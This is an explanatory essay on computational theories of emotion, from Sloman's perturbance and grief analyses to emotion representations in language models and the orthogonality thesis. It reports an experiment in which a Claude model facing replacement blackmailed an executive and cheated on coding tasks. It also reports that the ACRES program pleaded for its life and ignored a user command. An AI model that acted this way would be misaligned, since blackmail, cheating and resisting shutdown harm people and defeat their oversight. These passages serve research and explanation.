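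When he dies, she learns one fact, but the structure remains. Its generators keep producing motives she can no longer satisfy, such as wanting to tell him a joke she has just heard. On the 1996 account, grief is the long process of reorganising this structure, during which highly insistent motives overload her limited capacity for thought. Beaudoin and colleagues point out that the reorganisation requires her to think about him a great deal, which can prolong the disturbance.

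Because insistence is a tendency, the widow's grief can continue while she is thinking about something else. Sloman describes long-term emotions of this kind as dispositions that rarely show, and then only when a reminder triggers them or competing demands on attention subside. The widow may laugh at lunch with a friend and still be grieving. At night, when nothing else occupies her, the same motives get her attention. Simon treated interrupts as events, so his theory had no obvious way to describe her grief during the lunch, when it wasn't interrupting her.

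The journal that published the analysis also printed several replies. Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, objected that it restricted the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected other possible functions. Grief might, for instance, bring relatives to help, or show them how seriously the mourner takes her commitments. The analysis does not exclude such functions, but it does not use them to explain why people grieve. Another objection in the commentaries was that an information-processing view is too limited for human emotions and that a theory needs to deal with motives. This is less damaging because the 1996 architecture does process motives, though it would count against treating grief as only a problem of updating beliefs.

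In his commentary, Dan Lloyd describes a perturbance he had while working on it. He was watching his one-year-old daughter open and close a cabinet door while he thought about the bereaved people in the paper. He imagined losing someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. His example fits the theory because an imagined loss captured his attention. It also shows that the loss of control can be brief and welcome, so distress cannot define the state.

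### Whether intelligence needs emotion

Many readers took the 1981 paper to mean that a robot must have emotions to be intelligent. *Analysis of a model of emotions* cites it, along with later theorists, for the claim that a machine with needs and only limited power and knowledge would have to be emotional to survive. In a commentary on the 1996 paper, Boden praises its message that emotions are essential to any complex intelligent system with conflicting motives in an unfriendly world. Beaudoin reproduces the commentary at length in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*.

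In 2004, Sloman rejected the reading that intelligence requires emotions. Intelligence may require a mechanism that can produce emotions as a side effect, without requiring the emotions themselves. Similarly, a household may need a smoke alarm sensitive enough to detect a small fire. Such an alarm will sometimes go off because of toast, but the household doesn't need the false alarms.

Boden refers to emotions "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", which makes it easy to confuse two claims. Sloman and Croucher did argue that an intelligent robot would need such mechanisms, but not that it would need the disturbed states that "emotion" can also mean. Sloman thought that much of the wider dispute came from the looseness of the word, an old complaint of his. The claim that intelligence needs emotion is trivially true if "emotion" covers every preference. He thought the claim false if the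 word covers only states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, because such states often get in the way of sensible decisions.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, suggested in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people should ask whether a machine could be intelligent without emotions. *The Emotion Machine* (2006) treats an emotional state as a way of thinking that arises when the mind switches some of its resources on and others off. An angry person, for example, may act faster and plan less. An intelligent machine would plausibly need several ways of thinking and a way to switch between them. Sloman could agree with that, and he acknowledged close connections between his research and Minsky's. But he denied that every such switch is an emotion in the narrower sense.

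In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on intelligence tests but showed little emotion and made disastrous decisions. One of them, whom he called Elliot, could spend an entire afternoon considering how to sort some documents. Damasio concluded from such cases that good decisions depend on emotion.

Sloman considers the inference obviously flawed because two abilities can depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other. For example, a power cut stops both a refrigerator and a radio, but the refrigerator doesn't need the radio to run. Similarly, frontal lobe damage might impair something that both emotion and decision-making use.

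The best defense of Damasio is that he went beyond observing two deficits together and proposed a mechanism, the *somatic marker*. This is a bodily signal, learned from past outcomes, that warns a person away from bad options before they have reasoned about them. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested it in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six patients with prefrontal damage drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but their penalties were so large that ten cards lost $250 on average. The other two paid only $50 a card, but ten cards gained $250.

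The healthy participants began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and to avoid them, before they could say which strategy was better. The patients showed no such sweating and kept choosing badly. If the warning comes before the reasoning, it comes early enough that it could guide the choice. A shared power supply alone would not lead us to expect that order.

Later experiments weakened this reply. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned participants more closely and found that those who chose well usually already knew enough about the decks to explain their choices. In the original task, the bad decks pay well at first, so participants learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe performed normally.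 This suggests that the patients had trouble reversing a learned preference. A mechanism for reversing preferences could serve both emotion and decision-making, as Sloman's objection requires.

Even if Damasio had fully proved his claim, he would have proved it only for the human brain. People might use emotional signals to make decisions because of how their brains evolved, while a robot could learn from losses in some other way. To show that *intelligence* needs emotion, one would have to show that no other design could do the same job.

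### Feeling and the body

A robot whose attention keeps returning to a lost companion might meet every condition in the 1996 analysis of grief and still feel nothing. People who follow William James in thinking of an emotion as the feeling of changes in one's own body would therefore say that the analysis describes the circumstances of grief but not the emotion itself.

Sloman answered by separating three things a robot might have. Its motives and control mechanisms could put it in an emotional state. To *feel* the emotion, it would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself. To have the full human range, including nausea and being startled, it would need a similar physiology or a simulation of bodily feedback. He thought even an almost disembodied mind could be excited at the prospect of a deep mathematical discovery and sorrowful when the proof failed. Sloman made much the same point in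 the title of another 1981 paper, "You don't need a soft skin to have a warm heart".

The mathematician's excitement supports the argument well because it seems to be mainly about the theorem. The mathematician's heart might also race, but a racing heart from climbing stairs doesn't keep anyone thinking about a theorem. The argument is weaker for panic or disgust, because it is harder to say what would be left of them without the body.

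In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) contrasted definitions based on facial expressions, physiological measures or felt bodily changes with theories that link emotions to mechanisms that are hard to observe. If an emotion requires a bodily episode, then either the widow has no emotion during lunch, or her grief consists of many short emotions with gaps between them. The word can be used this way, but this definition doesn't explain what connects the episodes.

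Boden defended leaving consciousness out of the 1996 paper. In the commentary that Beaudoin reproduces, she argues that the control of attention is at least as important to emotion as conscious sensation. She notes that the bereaved people in the paper often describe their grief in terms of attention, such as being unable to stop thinking about the dead person, and say less about a pure quality of feeling. She adds that psychologists in general are wise to set consciousness aside, because philosophers do not yet understand the concept.

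This is a good defence of a research strategy, but it doesn't answer the question about the robot. Self-monitoring would give the robot information about its disturbed state, which it could use to report the disturbance or try to end it, but having that information may not be the same as feeling something. The 1981 argument can support its conclusion only if "emotion" means a state that controls thought and action.

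### Perturbance and repetitive thought

In his 1994 thesis, Beaudoin introduced the word *perturbance* for a state in which insistent motives or thoughts disrupt, or tend to disrupt, the control of attention. The term let researchers study this state despite their disagreement over definitions, without first settling whether to call it emotion. Sloman had called it emotion in the 1980s and later renamed it "tertiary emotion". Beaudoin and colleagues returned to "perturbance" in 2020 because they wanted a technical term.

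They applied it to *repetitive thought*, which psychologists study because it occurs in many disorders, including depression, anxiety and insomnia. The psychologist Edward Watkins recommended that term in 2008, partly because it was free of theory. His list included worry, rumination, planning, problem solving and mind wandering. Beaudoin and colleagues object that the term covers processes that differ in important ways, and that any explanation must still account for what generates the thoughts, what lets them interrupt, and what determines how long a person dwells on them.

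Perturbance depends on what would happen if a person tried to stop thinking about something, not on how often they think about it. A novelist and a worried parent might each think about the same teenage boy 50 times in an afternoon, but only the novelist, who is using him as a character, can put him aside when the phone rings. Perturbance can also be present when the thoughts are absent, if a demanding job is temporarily keeping them out.

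Insistence is distinct from importance. Beaudoin and colleagues give the example of an earworm, a tune that keeps running through someone's head. It can be very insistent even if it is neither important nor urgent and doesn't influence what the person does. Few people would call it an emotion. Perturbance is therefore broader than emotion, and a robot might have perturbances without having emotions. The seventh step of the 1981 argument needs something more, such as a connection with what the robot cares about.

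*Limerence* is the early phase of romantic love, in which thoughts of the other person constantly intrude. Beaudoin and colleagues see it as the reverse of grief, because the mind is building an attachment structure instead of dismantling one. In both states, the person may notice that their attention is out of control but be unable to do much about it. Beaudoin and colleagues add that many psychological theories limit emotions to a few hours, so they don't easily accommodate either state.

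Beaudoin also applied his theory of sleep onset, which holds that insistent motives delay sleep, partly because a person in bed has few other things to think about and is too tired to postpone the motives. He proposed *serial diverse imagining*, in which the person pictures a series of unrelated scenes. The scenes should leave less capacity for worry and resemble the drifting images that normally come before sleep. If the technique works, that will be only modest evidence for the theory, since one might expect a pleasant distraction to help without assuming motive generators. Evidence for the architecture would have to come from a prediction that simpler accounts of distraction do not make. The 2020 paper offers a framework and a research programme more than a test of such a prediction.

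### Emotion representations in language models

Large language models are programs trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as assistants. Researchers have recently found patterns inside them that correspond to emotions. These patterns come from training, so they might seem to confirm the prediction that machines would develop emotions without anyone building them in.

Chenxi Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025). They gave models matched scenarios with good and bad events, had them respond with different emotions, and compared the resulting internal activity. Each emotion had a characteristic direction in that activity that was consistent across scenarios. They then traced the neurons and other components that produced it. By adjusting these components directly, they got the model to express the intended emotion in 99.65 per cent of test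 cases, which was better than asking for the emotion in the prompt.

That experiment concerned how a model writes. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also studied what a model does, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked on other tasks.

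In one test, the model played an email assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening the pattern for desperation raised this to 72 per cent, while strengthening the pattern for calm reduced it to zero. The desperation pattern also became more active when the model repeatedly failed at programming tasks it could not solve honestly, and strengthening that pattern made cheating more common. The researchers call these states "functional emotions" and say they do not show that the model feels anything.

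The results are good evidence that a representation of an emotion can change a model's decisions. This is a kind of modulation, which Sloman and Croucher's theory includes along with interruption. But they explain the disturbance by competition for limited thinking capacity, which neither experiment set up. The researchers either strengthened a pattern from outside or observed how it responded to the text the model was processing. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage and do not continuously track one character's mood. In the 1996 account, grief requires something that persists while the mourner is occupied with other things.

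A further difficulty is that the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a model could learn to connect desperation with blackmail by predicting what desperate people in that writing do next. But Sloman and Croucher's robot would not need to have read about emotions or met an emotional person, because its disturbances would come from having too much to look after and too little time.

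A more relevant experiment would give a model a long task and an unrelated concern, and instruct it to leave the concern until later. Researchers could measure whether the concern still took up capacity and worsened performance on the main task, and whether the effect grew as they reduced the available capacity. To rule out imitation, they would also have to find the effect in a system that had not learned from human descriptions of worry.

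## Emotion as a built-in part or as a by-product

The robot in the 1981 argument would have motives, a filter and a planner, but no part for producing emotion. Its emotions would be *by-products*, states that the other parts get into when they run together. Several theorists instead included a part for emotion in their designs. This mechanism detects a certain kind of event and puts the mind into an emotional state, which helps it to cope.

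The question is older than computers. Charles Darwin thought that emotional expressions result from overflows of nervous excitement and may have no function in adults. Oatley and Johnson-Laird offered the faces people make while talking on the telephone as an example. But they argued that emotions do have a function, and proposed a mechanism to perform it.

### A signal without a message

Their theory assumes that the mind consists of many processors, each with its own goal. Such a system can deadlock when two processors each wait for a result from the other. The usual remedy is a hierarchy, with an operating system at the top that controls what the others run and when. But the operating system has to work out the content of each message it sends, and there may not be time for that when something goes wrong.

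Oatley and Johnson-Laird therefore added a cruder kind of communication, which they thought was also older in evolution. An *emotion signal* has no internal structure and does not stand for anything. It spreads through the whole system like a hormone, turning some processors on and others off, and so puts the system into one of a few *emotion modes*. The input is a change in how well a plan seems to be going, which the person may not have noticed consciously. The output is a mode that brings a few goals and actions to the front:

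| Mode | What has happened to the plan | What the mode prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Its subgoals are succeeding | Carrying on, with adjustments |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed or an active goal has gone | Doing nothing, or looking for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stopping, watching closely, perhaps escaping |
| Anger | Something is blocking an active plan | Trying harder, or attacking |
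| Disgust | Something has violated a goal about taste | Rejecting the substance, or withdrawing |

They chose these five emotions mainly because people in different cultures recognise the matching facial expressions. They left out surprise and interest, which they thought might be aspects of many emotions, and accepted that further evidence could change the number.

A mode limits the possible actions without determining which one follows. A crayfish has special processors that trigger its escape when they detect particular cues. A frightened mammal, by contrast, may freeze, run or fight, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird speculate that fear evolved in animals that had such a choice.

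In adults, a full emotion usually also includes a judgement about what has happened. In one example, Xavier promises to feed Yolande's cat while she is on holiday, then forgets, and the cat disappears. His underlying mode is sadness. It becomes remorse because he realises that Yolande will think him untrustworthy, which contradicts his picture of himself. With a different judgement, the same mode might become disappointment, so five signals can underlie an indefinite number of emotions. A mode can also occur with very little awareness. A speaker may lean forward and talk loudly, but not feel angry until somebody asks what is wrong.

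Beaudoin and Sloman objected that most such changes in plans are unemotional. A man who plans to make an omelette but finds he has only one egg might make toast instead. His plan has failed, but nobody would call him sad or angry. People make dozens of such changes in an ordinary day.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird could reply by distinguishing local from global difficulties, as their paper does. A difficulty is local if the person can see what to do next and nothing threatens self-preservation, so they patch the plan and continue. It becomes global when something threatens self-preservation, when the person cannot solve the problem with what they have, or when the event shows that two of their goals are incompatible. Oatley and Johnson-Laird contrast an experienced programmer, who finds a bug and sees how to fix it, with a novice facing a computer that is simply waiting for input. The novice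 becomes anxious because they do not know whether their mistake was stupid or whether the next key will make things worse.

This answers the omelette case without circularity, because an observer could check whether the cook had another meal available without asking how he felt. But Oatley and Johnson-Laird also hold that a person dealing with local difficulties stays in the mode of happiness, so the cook is in an emotional mode, as is anyone whose day is going tolerably well. They measure the intensity of an emotion by how much of the system the mode has taken over, so they could say that his happiness is too slight to notice. Beaudoin and Sloman could answer that people don't usually call such a slight state an emotion, and the remaining disagreement would be mostly about the word.

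In the theory, each mode tends to suppress the others, but two modes may conflict and the system may swing between them. Oatley and Johnson-Laird said that no one could fully specify how the processors would behave without first simulating them.

### A database that complains

The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda and his colleague Jaap Swagerman did have a program, ACRES (Artificial Concern Realization System), which they described in 1987 in "Can computers feel?" It implements Frijda's theory that emotions arise when an event affects a *concern* (a deep and lasting need). In 1993, David Moffat, Frijda and Hans Phaf examined the program in detail in *Analysis of a model of emotions*.

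ACRES is an interface to a database, and it is supposed to fetch data when a user asks for it. It has these concerns, with the most important first:

1. to stay alive;
2. to receive input promptly;
3. to receive input without mistakes;
4. to receive varied input;
5. to answer the user's queries;
6. to turn a debugging display on or off when told to.

ACRES takes as input whatever the user types, along with the pauses and spelling mistakes. It compares each event with a condition attached to each concern. If the match is strong, it sends that concern's ready-made reaction to a planner and outputs a message in capital letters, such as a complaint about being kept waiting. The messages are meant to change the user's behaviour. A user who ignores them loses permission to alter the database, and later to read it.

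A concern can also take control of what the program does, which Frijda called *control precedence*. The user has to enter the command "kill" twice to end a session, and after the first time ACRES responds with pleas for its life. In the sample session, the user then enters a command to turn off debugging, but ACRES does not carry it out and continues to output pleas. A separate monitor labels the program's states. After the user had typed the same command repeatedly and slowly, the monitor reported self-hatred at 89 per cent, anger at 88 per cent and disgust at 79 per cent.

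### Thirteen requirements

Moffat drew up a list of 13 requirements for any model of emotion and compared ACRES with it. The program should have a real task besides being emotional, several concerns of unequal importance, and some control over its surroundings. Its behaviour should fit the emotions it reports, and it should interrupt a minor task when something affects a major concern. Moffat had not written ACRES, but he drew up the list after it existed, which the paper admits makes the test somewhat circular.

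According to the paper, ACRES broadly met the first ten requirements and partly met the eleventh, which was to spend more effort on important concerns than on minor ones. It failed the last two because it could not distinguish situations too urgent for careful planning from those that left time for it, and because its emotions did not vary properly in intensity. For example, it always made the same complaint when a user typed too slowly.

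Moffat and his colleagues thought the program's behaviour was plausible, and noticed that its messages seemed to make users type faster. This is weak support for the theory behind the program, because a car's alarm also gets drivers to fasten their seat belts without showing that the car has emotions.

ACRES could be angry one minute and happy the next. Human moods last longer, partly because hormones change more slowly than thoughts, but the researchers also blamed the program's lack of memory. It kept almost no record of what it had recently wanted, so it could not stay annoyed about it, or notice that a complaint had failed and try something else.

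It also contradicted itself, praising a user who quickly typed the same command again and again for speed while scolding the user for monotony. The researchers traced this to the planner, which worked in isolation, so no concern could count against a plan until the planner had finished it. They proposed giving every concern access to plans still under construction, which they called *motivational visibility*. They also used this idea to explain how people control their emotions. An employee about to tell his boss what he thinks of him can foresee losing his job, and his concern about the job can stop the remark or weaken the anger behind it.

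When the researchers looked in the code for what made some concerns emotional, they found only an arbitrary cut-off for importance. The first four concerns were above it and so counted as emotional, while the last two fell below it. If a programmer had lowered the cut-off, fetching data would have become an emotional concern, although the program would have contained no new kind of process.

Sloman later warned against reading too much into such labels. A designer can add a component called "emotion" that tests for certain conditions and produces typical behaviour, perhaps with variables called "angry" or "pleased". He considered these models shallow but did not object to using them for entertainment or teaching, and he had written one himself, in which simulated robots could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy. ACRES is less shallow because its outbursts serve its concerns, but its code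 did not distinguish being emotional about something from simply wanting it very much.

Moffat and his colleagues suggested a better distinction. The creature first responds to each concern with a habitual reaction, and if that works, it is motivated but not emotional. Emotion arises when the habit fails, or when the creature expects it to fail or feels that it has little control. Something like Oatley and Johnson-Laird's signal then arouses the whole system to deal with the problem. An animal that needs food and goes looking for it is merely hungry. If it finds nothing, it may become angry, then frustrated, and finally despairing. If somebody then offers it food, it will feel great relief, even if it is no hungrier than when it set out.

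The proposal explains well why hunger is a motive that can lead to emotions without being one. It works less well for a driver who brakes in time to avoid a child and is shaking a minute later, since the habitual reaction worked. The researchers could say that the driver had little confidence in the brakes when braking. But delight at unexpected good news is harder to explain, because no habit has failed and the person doesn't need to do anything. The proposal was also only a design, and the paper reports no version of ACRES that tested it.

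### Layers and alarms

Sloman's later scheme, CogAff, takes its name from the Cognition and Affect project at Birmingham. Instead of choosing a list of emotions and building a mechanism for them, it lays out the kinds of mechanism a mind could have and asks what states they make possible. It sorts mechanisms by whether they deal with perception, action or the central processing in between, and it divides each of these into three layers:

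- The *reactive* layer responds directly to what it detects. It may choose between competing responses, but only by something like letting the strongest win.
- The *deliberative* layer represents several possible courses of action, each with a number of steps, and compares them before the creature acts.
- The self-monitoring layer carries out the meta-management described earlier.

That makes nine compartments, and many creatures have mechanisms in only some of them. H-CogAff, the version for humans, has many mechanisms in every compartment, all running at once.

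The scheme also includes *alarms*, because careful processing may be too slow in an emergency. An alarm takes inputs from many parts of the system. When it detects a simple pattern in them, it sends outputs to many other parts and can rapidly reorganise everything the creature is doing. Sloman calls such a mechanism fast and "therefore relatively stupid".

He used the layers to separate three classes of emotion. *Primary emotions* need only reactive mechanisms. The standard example is being startled by a bang. *Secondary emotions* also need deliberation. Someone sitting comfortably at home can be apprehensive about a risky plan for next week only if they can represent what might go wrong. *Tertiary emotions* are emotional perturbances, such as infatuation, and require the third layer. If a famous person points out a lecturer's silly mistake in public, the lecturer may go on feeling humiliated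 all evening while trying to think about something else.

An everyday word such as "fear" can cover all three. In Sloman's example, a rabbit and a human are both in the path of a wildebeest stampede. The same sort of alarm might go off in each, but the human's fear can have complexities that the rabbit's cannot, such as the thought of who will look after the children. Sloman accepts that one could define fear very generally, as a state in which some mechanism detects a need to avoid, escape or prevent something harmful, but he denies that every case must share a mechanism in the way that all oxides contain oxygen. Oatley and Johnson-Laird hold almost the opposite view, that every episode of anxiety involves the same signal.

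In other respects the two theories are more similar than they seem. H-CogAff has a component specialised for emergencies, an alarm, which is fast, crude and affects the whole system, much like an emotion signal. By calling emotions by-products, Sloman means that alarms exist to redirect the system quickly, which they can do without producing anything people would call an emotion, and that no single component is common to all emotions. He attributes long-term emotions, such as jealousy, to slower mechanisms that are easier to suppress.

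Sloman called the CogAff scheme a crude first draft, and he thought even H-CogAff was too simple to take seriously as a model of a human mind.

### The case for a component

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), three researchers at IBM, made the most direct attack on Sloman's position in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (IBM research report RC22660). They praised much of his architecture but considered it incomplete, and perhaps unworkable, without a mechanism for emotion. They wanted this mechanism to coordinate the layers, allow flexible responses to new situations, help the system learn what things mean, and enable it to acquire new goals and act on them.

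Their own design, Joshua Blue, is a network of concepts. Activity, which they call "interest", flows from each concept to those connected with it. Emotion enters through two settings. *Valence* is how good or bad something is. Each concept has a valence, and so does the whole system, whose valence amounts to its mood. *Arousal* controls how far interest spreads and how likely a concept is to reach consciousness. Experience, including pain and pleasure, changes these two settings, which in turn change what the system attends to, remembers and tries to bring about.

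More interest flows to concepts whose valence is close to the system's own. Suppose valence runs from −10 to 10 and the concept "beach" is connected with two memories, a stolen wallet at −5 and a wonderful swim at 7. If the system's mood is −6, the wallet is 1 unit away and the swim is 13 units away, so the beach will mainly bring back the theft. In a mood of 6, it will mainly bring back the swim. This bias doesn't require a specific rule about beaches. People show a similar bias, known as mood-congruent recall.

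Sloman considers emotion a by-product, but he also says that emotions can get in the way of sensible decisions, which they could not do if they had no effects. The report is therefore wrong to say that he gives emotion no direct causal role because he considers it a by-product. By-products can have effects: a traffic jam is a by-product of many separate journeys, and it can make an ambulance late. Sloman's position can therefore accommodate the experiments that Alvarado and her colleagues cite, in which psychologists changed people's emotional state and found effects on memory, perception and attention. Those experiments show that emotional states have effects, but not whether a special mechanism produces the states.

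Alvarado and colleagues make a stronger case about pleasant moods. They cite research by the psychologist Alice Isen in which positive feelings improved problem solving and learning, and they point out that neither alarms nor conflicts over limited resources explain this well. A theory based on disturbance explains little about why a cheerful person might find a solution that a neutral one misses. Sloman could reply that a cheerful mood is not an emotion in his narrow sense, but he would still need to explain how the mood works. A setting like valence would be a reasonable candidate, and nothing in CogAff rules it out. Sloman himself mentions that designers might learn from brain science about the chemical control of large networks of neurons.

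They also argue that a shared mechanism would greatly reduce the design work. Without one, a programmer would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response. This is a good reason to have some signal that all the parts can use, but an alarm is also such a signal. Two settings also can't distinguish many situations. A burglar on the stairs and an insult from a colleague may both produce strongly negative valence and high arousal, but the first calls for hiding and the second for an argument. The report acknowledges that further dimensions, such as how much control a person seems to have, matter for particular emotions, but its designers expected two to capture most of what is important. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes separate anxiety from anger immediately, but they require a more complicated mechanism.

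A further argument is that living organisms are the only complete intelligent systems known to work, and they have emotions, so it is prudent to copy organisms. A designer still has to decide which of their features to build in and which will emerge on their own. Here the report is surprisingly close to Sloman. Joshua Blue has built-in valence, arousal and two motives, to seek pleasure and eliminate pain, while what Sloman calls secondary and tertiary emotions are expected to emerge from experience. So neither Joshua Blue nor H-CogAff would have a component for jealousy or guilt. The report gives no test results, only expectations about how the system will develop.

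### What could settle the dispute

Observing a system's behaviour is not enough to tell whether emotion is a built-in part of it or a by-product. Sloman points out that infinitely many architectures could produce any given lifetime of behaviour, including tangled ones with no identifiable parts. Researchers have to look inside the system, or interfere with it and see what changes.

The theories predict different effects from damage. If Oatley and Johnson-Laird are right, damage should tend to remove emotions according to the modes in their theory. An injury that destroyed the signal for disgust would remove both disgust at rotten meat and the feeling on which more complicated kinds of loathing depend, but would spare anger. If Sloman is right, damage should tend to remove emotions according to the layers in his. Someone might still jump at a bang but no longer dread next week's operation,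 and might also lose the kinds of anger and joy that depend on the same layer as the dread. Disabling the IBM mechanism should do more general harm, including to learning and memory. Actual brain injuries are rarely this selective because one injury can affect several mechanisms, which was also the difficulty with Damasio's patients.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird cite a 1983 finding by Paul Ekman and his colleagues that several basic emotions are physiologically distinguishable. This fits the idea that emotions are a small set of built-in modes. But the differences could also come from what people are preparing to do, since running away and fighting make different demands on the body.

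Working programs can settle some of the claims about what is possible. Sloman notes that a single example is enough to show that something can occur. A robot that had no mechanism for emotion but coped well with many goals and a changing world would refute the suggestion that an architecture without one is unworkable. Researchers could also compare the robot nursemaid's performance with and without valence and arousal, though neither result would show how people work.

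For living things, the choice between part and by-product may also be too simple. Oatley and Johnson-Laird observe that evolution often turns side effects into functions. For example, delays in biochemical systems tend to make them oscillate, and organisms now use such oscillations to keep time with day and night. A disturbance that began as a by-product of limited attention could likewise have acquired a use and become a built-in part, perhaps because other people noticed it and came to help.

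Much of the dispute depends on what "emotion" means. Alvarado and her colleagues deliberately extend the word beyond strong states such as fear and anger to influences on thought that people seldom notice, and they argue that a science can study something long before it can define it. Sloman agrees that concepts become more precise as theories improve, as "mass" and "force" did in physics. But he also complains that the word is used loosely, and this looseness affects whether a mind can be said to have a mechanism for emotion. A mind may well have one if the word covers the settings that make a gloomy person remember gloomy things. If it covers only states like infatuation, even the IBM design has no part that exists to produce them.

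Part of the disagreement is about how the brain works, so agreeing on a definition of "emotion" would not settle it. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, there is a small, fixed set of signals, and the same one is at work whenever a person is afraid, whether of a dog or of a tax inspection. Sloman expects the machinery in those two cases to be quite different.

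## From designable motives to the independence of intelligence and final goals

Sloman and his critics disagreed about whether a mind needs a part for emotion, but they all described machines whose concerns a designer had to choose. Frijda and Swagerman gave ACRES a ranked list of six concerns. Beaudoin and Sloman gave the nursemaid a disposition to look after each baby, and they could have made it care about the fences instead. It is less clear whether a designer could give a machine almost any aim or whether some aims are incompatible with great intelligence. The orthogonality thesis, from the later literature on advanced AI, holds that the choice is almost unlimited.

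### What the thesis claims

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He claims that an agent could exist with more or less any combination of the two. For example, an agent could be extremely intelligent and have no basic goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

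Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He does not formally define final goals, but he equates them with purposes and contrasts them with subgoals, which an agent adopts as means and changes as it learns more. Beaudoin and Sloman made nearly the same distinction between non-derivative and derivative motives. The teacher's wish for her neighbour to be comfortable would be a final goal, and her wish to buy leeks would be a subgoal.

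The narrow definition of intelligence matters because many people would say that a really intelligent being must have sensible aims. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes, but when planning ahead he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man could still be intelligent, since he might be exceptionally good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

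Bostrom treats morality in the same way. There may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but an agent might be superb at prediction and planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. This makes the thesis easier to defend but leaves open whether a *wise* agent would necessarily have good goals. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the thesis depends on this instrumental notion of intelligence, whereas the claim that people may lose control of superintelligent machines requires a notion of general intelligence. If they are right, an argument about the dangers of AI cannot simply use both claims as premises.

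The words "more or less" cover several qualifications. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives. A goal may also have to be connected to an agent's decisions to count as the agent's own, which takes processing power. Engraving an instruction on the nursemaid's casing, for example, would not give it a new motive. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal would be easy.

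The name of the thesis can suggest a stronger claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make the thesis a claim about which goals intelligent machines are likely to have. Every combination of intelligence and goals could be possible even if the methods people actually use to build intelligent machines nearly always produced only a few kinds of goals.

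### Bostrom's arguments

Bostrom argues that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. A route-finding program uses the same method whether the driver is going to a hospital or a casino, and making it better at finding routes would not bias it towards the hospital.

Bostrom also warns against assuming that any highly intelligent being would value scientific curiosity or refined culture, as learned people often do. He sees human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. An intelligent alien might well care about food, injury and offspring, because evolution tends to produce creatures with such concerns, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them for its own sake.

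Someone could object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover certain truths, perhaps about what is good, and that believing them would be enough to motivate it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume, however, so he describes three ways in which it could survive even if some beliefs do motivate:

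- The agent could have other desires strong enough to override the effect of those beliefs.
- An agent could be as intelligent as one likes without ever acquiring those beliefs.
- Someone might be able to build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires, and still make it pursue any chosen goal.

The appeal to overriding desires slightly weakens the thesis. If an intelligent sand counter discovered what was good, it would have a second motive that nobody had given it, although it would go on counting sand. The thesis would still be right about what the machine did, but it would describe the machine's motives less accurately.

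### Armstrong's arguments

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis because he considers the original false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient, and an agent that wanted this would probably never have become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function as an intelligent being. Armstrong excludes such goals and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the rest. He needs no separate argument for less intelligent agents, because it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

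Armstrong starts with ideal agents such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal someone connects to it. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking an agent with similar powers to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent succeeds, a real machine with that goal is possible.

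The weak point is that the designer might not succeed. It would find the best possible machine for the goal, but for some goals even that machine might be a poor one. Armstrong tries to shift the burden of proof by arguing that anyone who denies the thesis for a given goal must hold that no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist, that a highly motivated human society could not design one in a million years, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. These claims are very implausible for the goal of making paperclips. They might be easier to believe for some stranger goal, but a critic would have to identify one.

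Armstrong then turns to machines that people might build. Some may have an explicit *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the machine should prefer them. The thesis is trivially true for these machines, because a programmer could replace the function and leave everything else alone. Armstrong accepts that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate utility function. For these he points to the great range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and argues that people who could build a human-level AI could build one with a goal similar to any that a human being has ever had.

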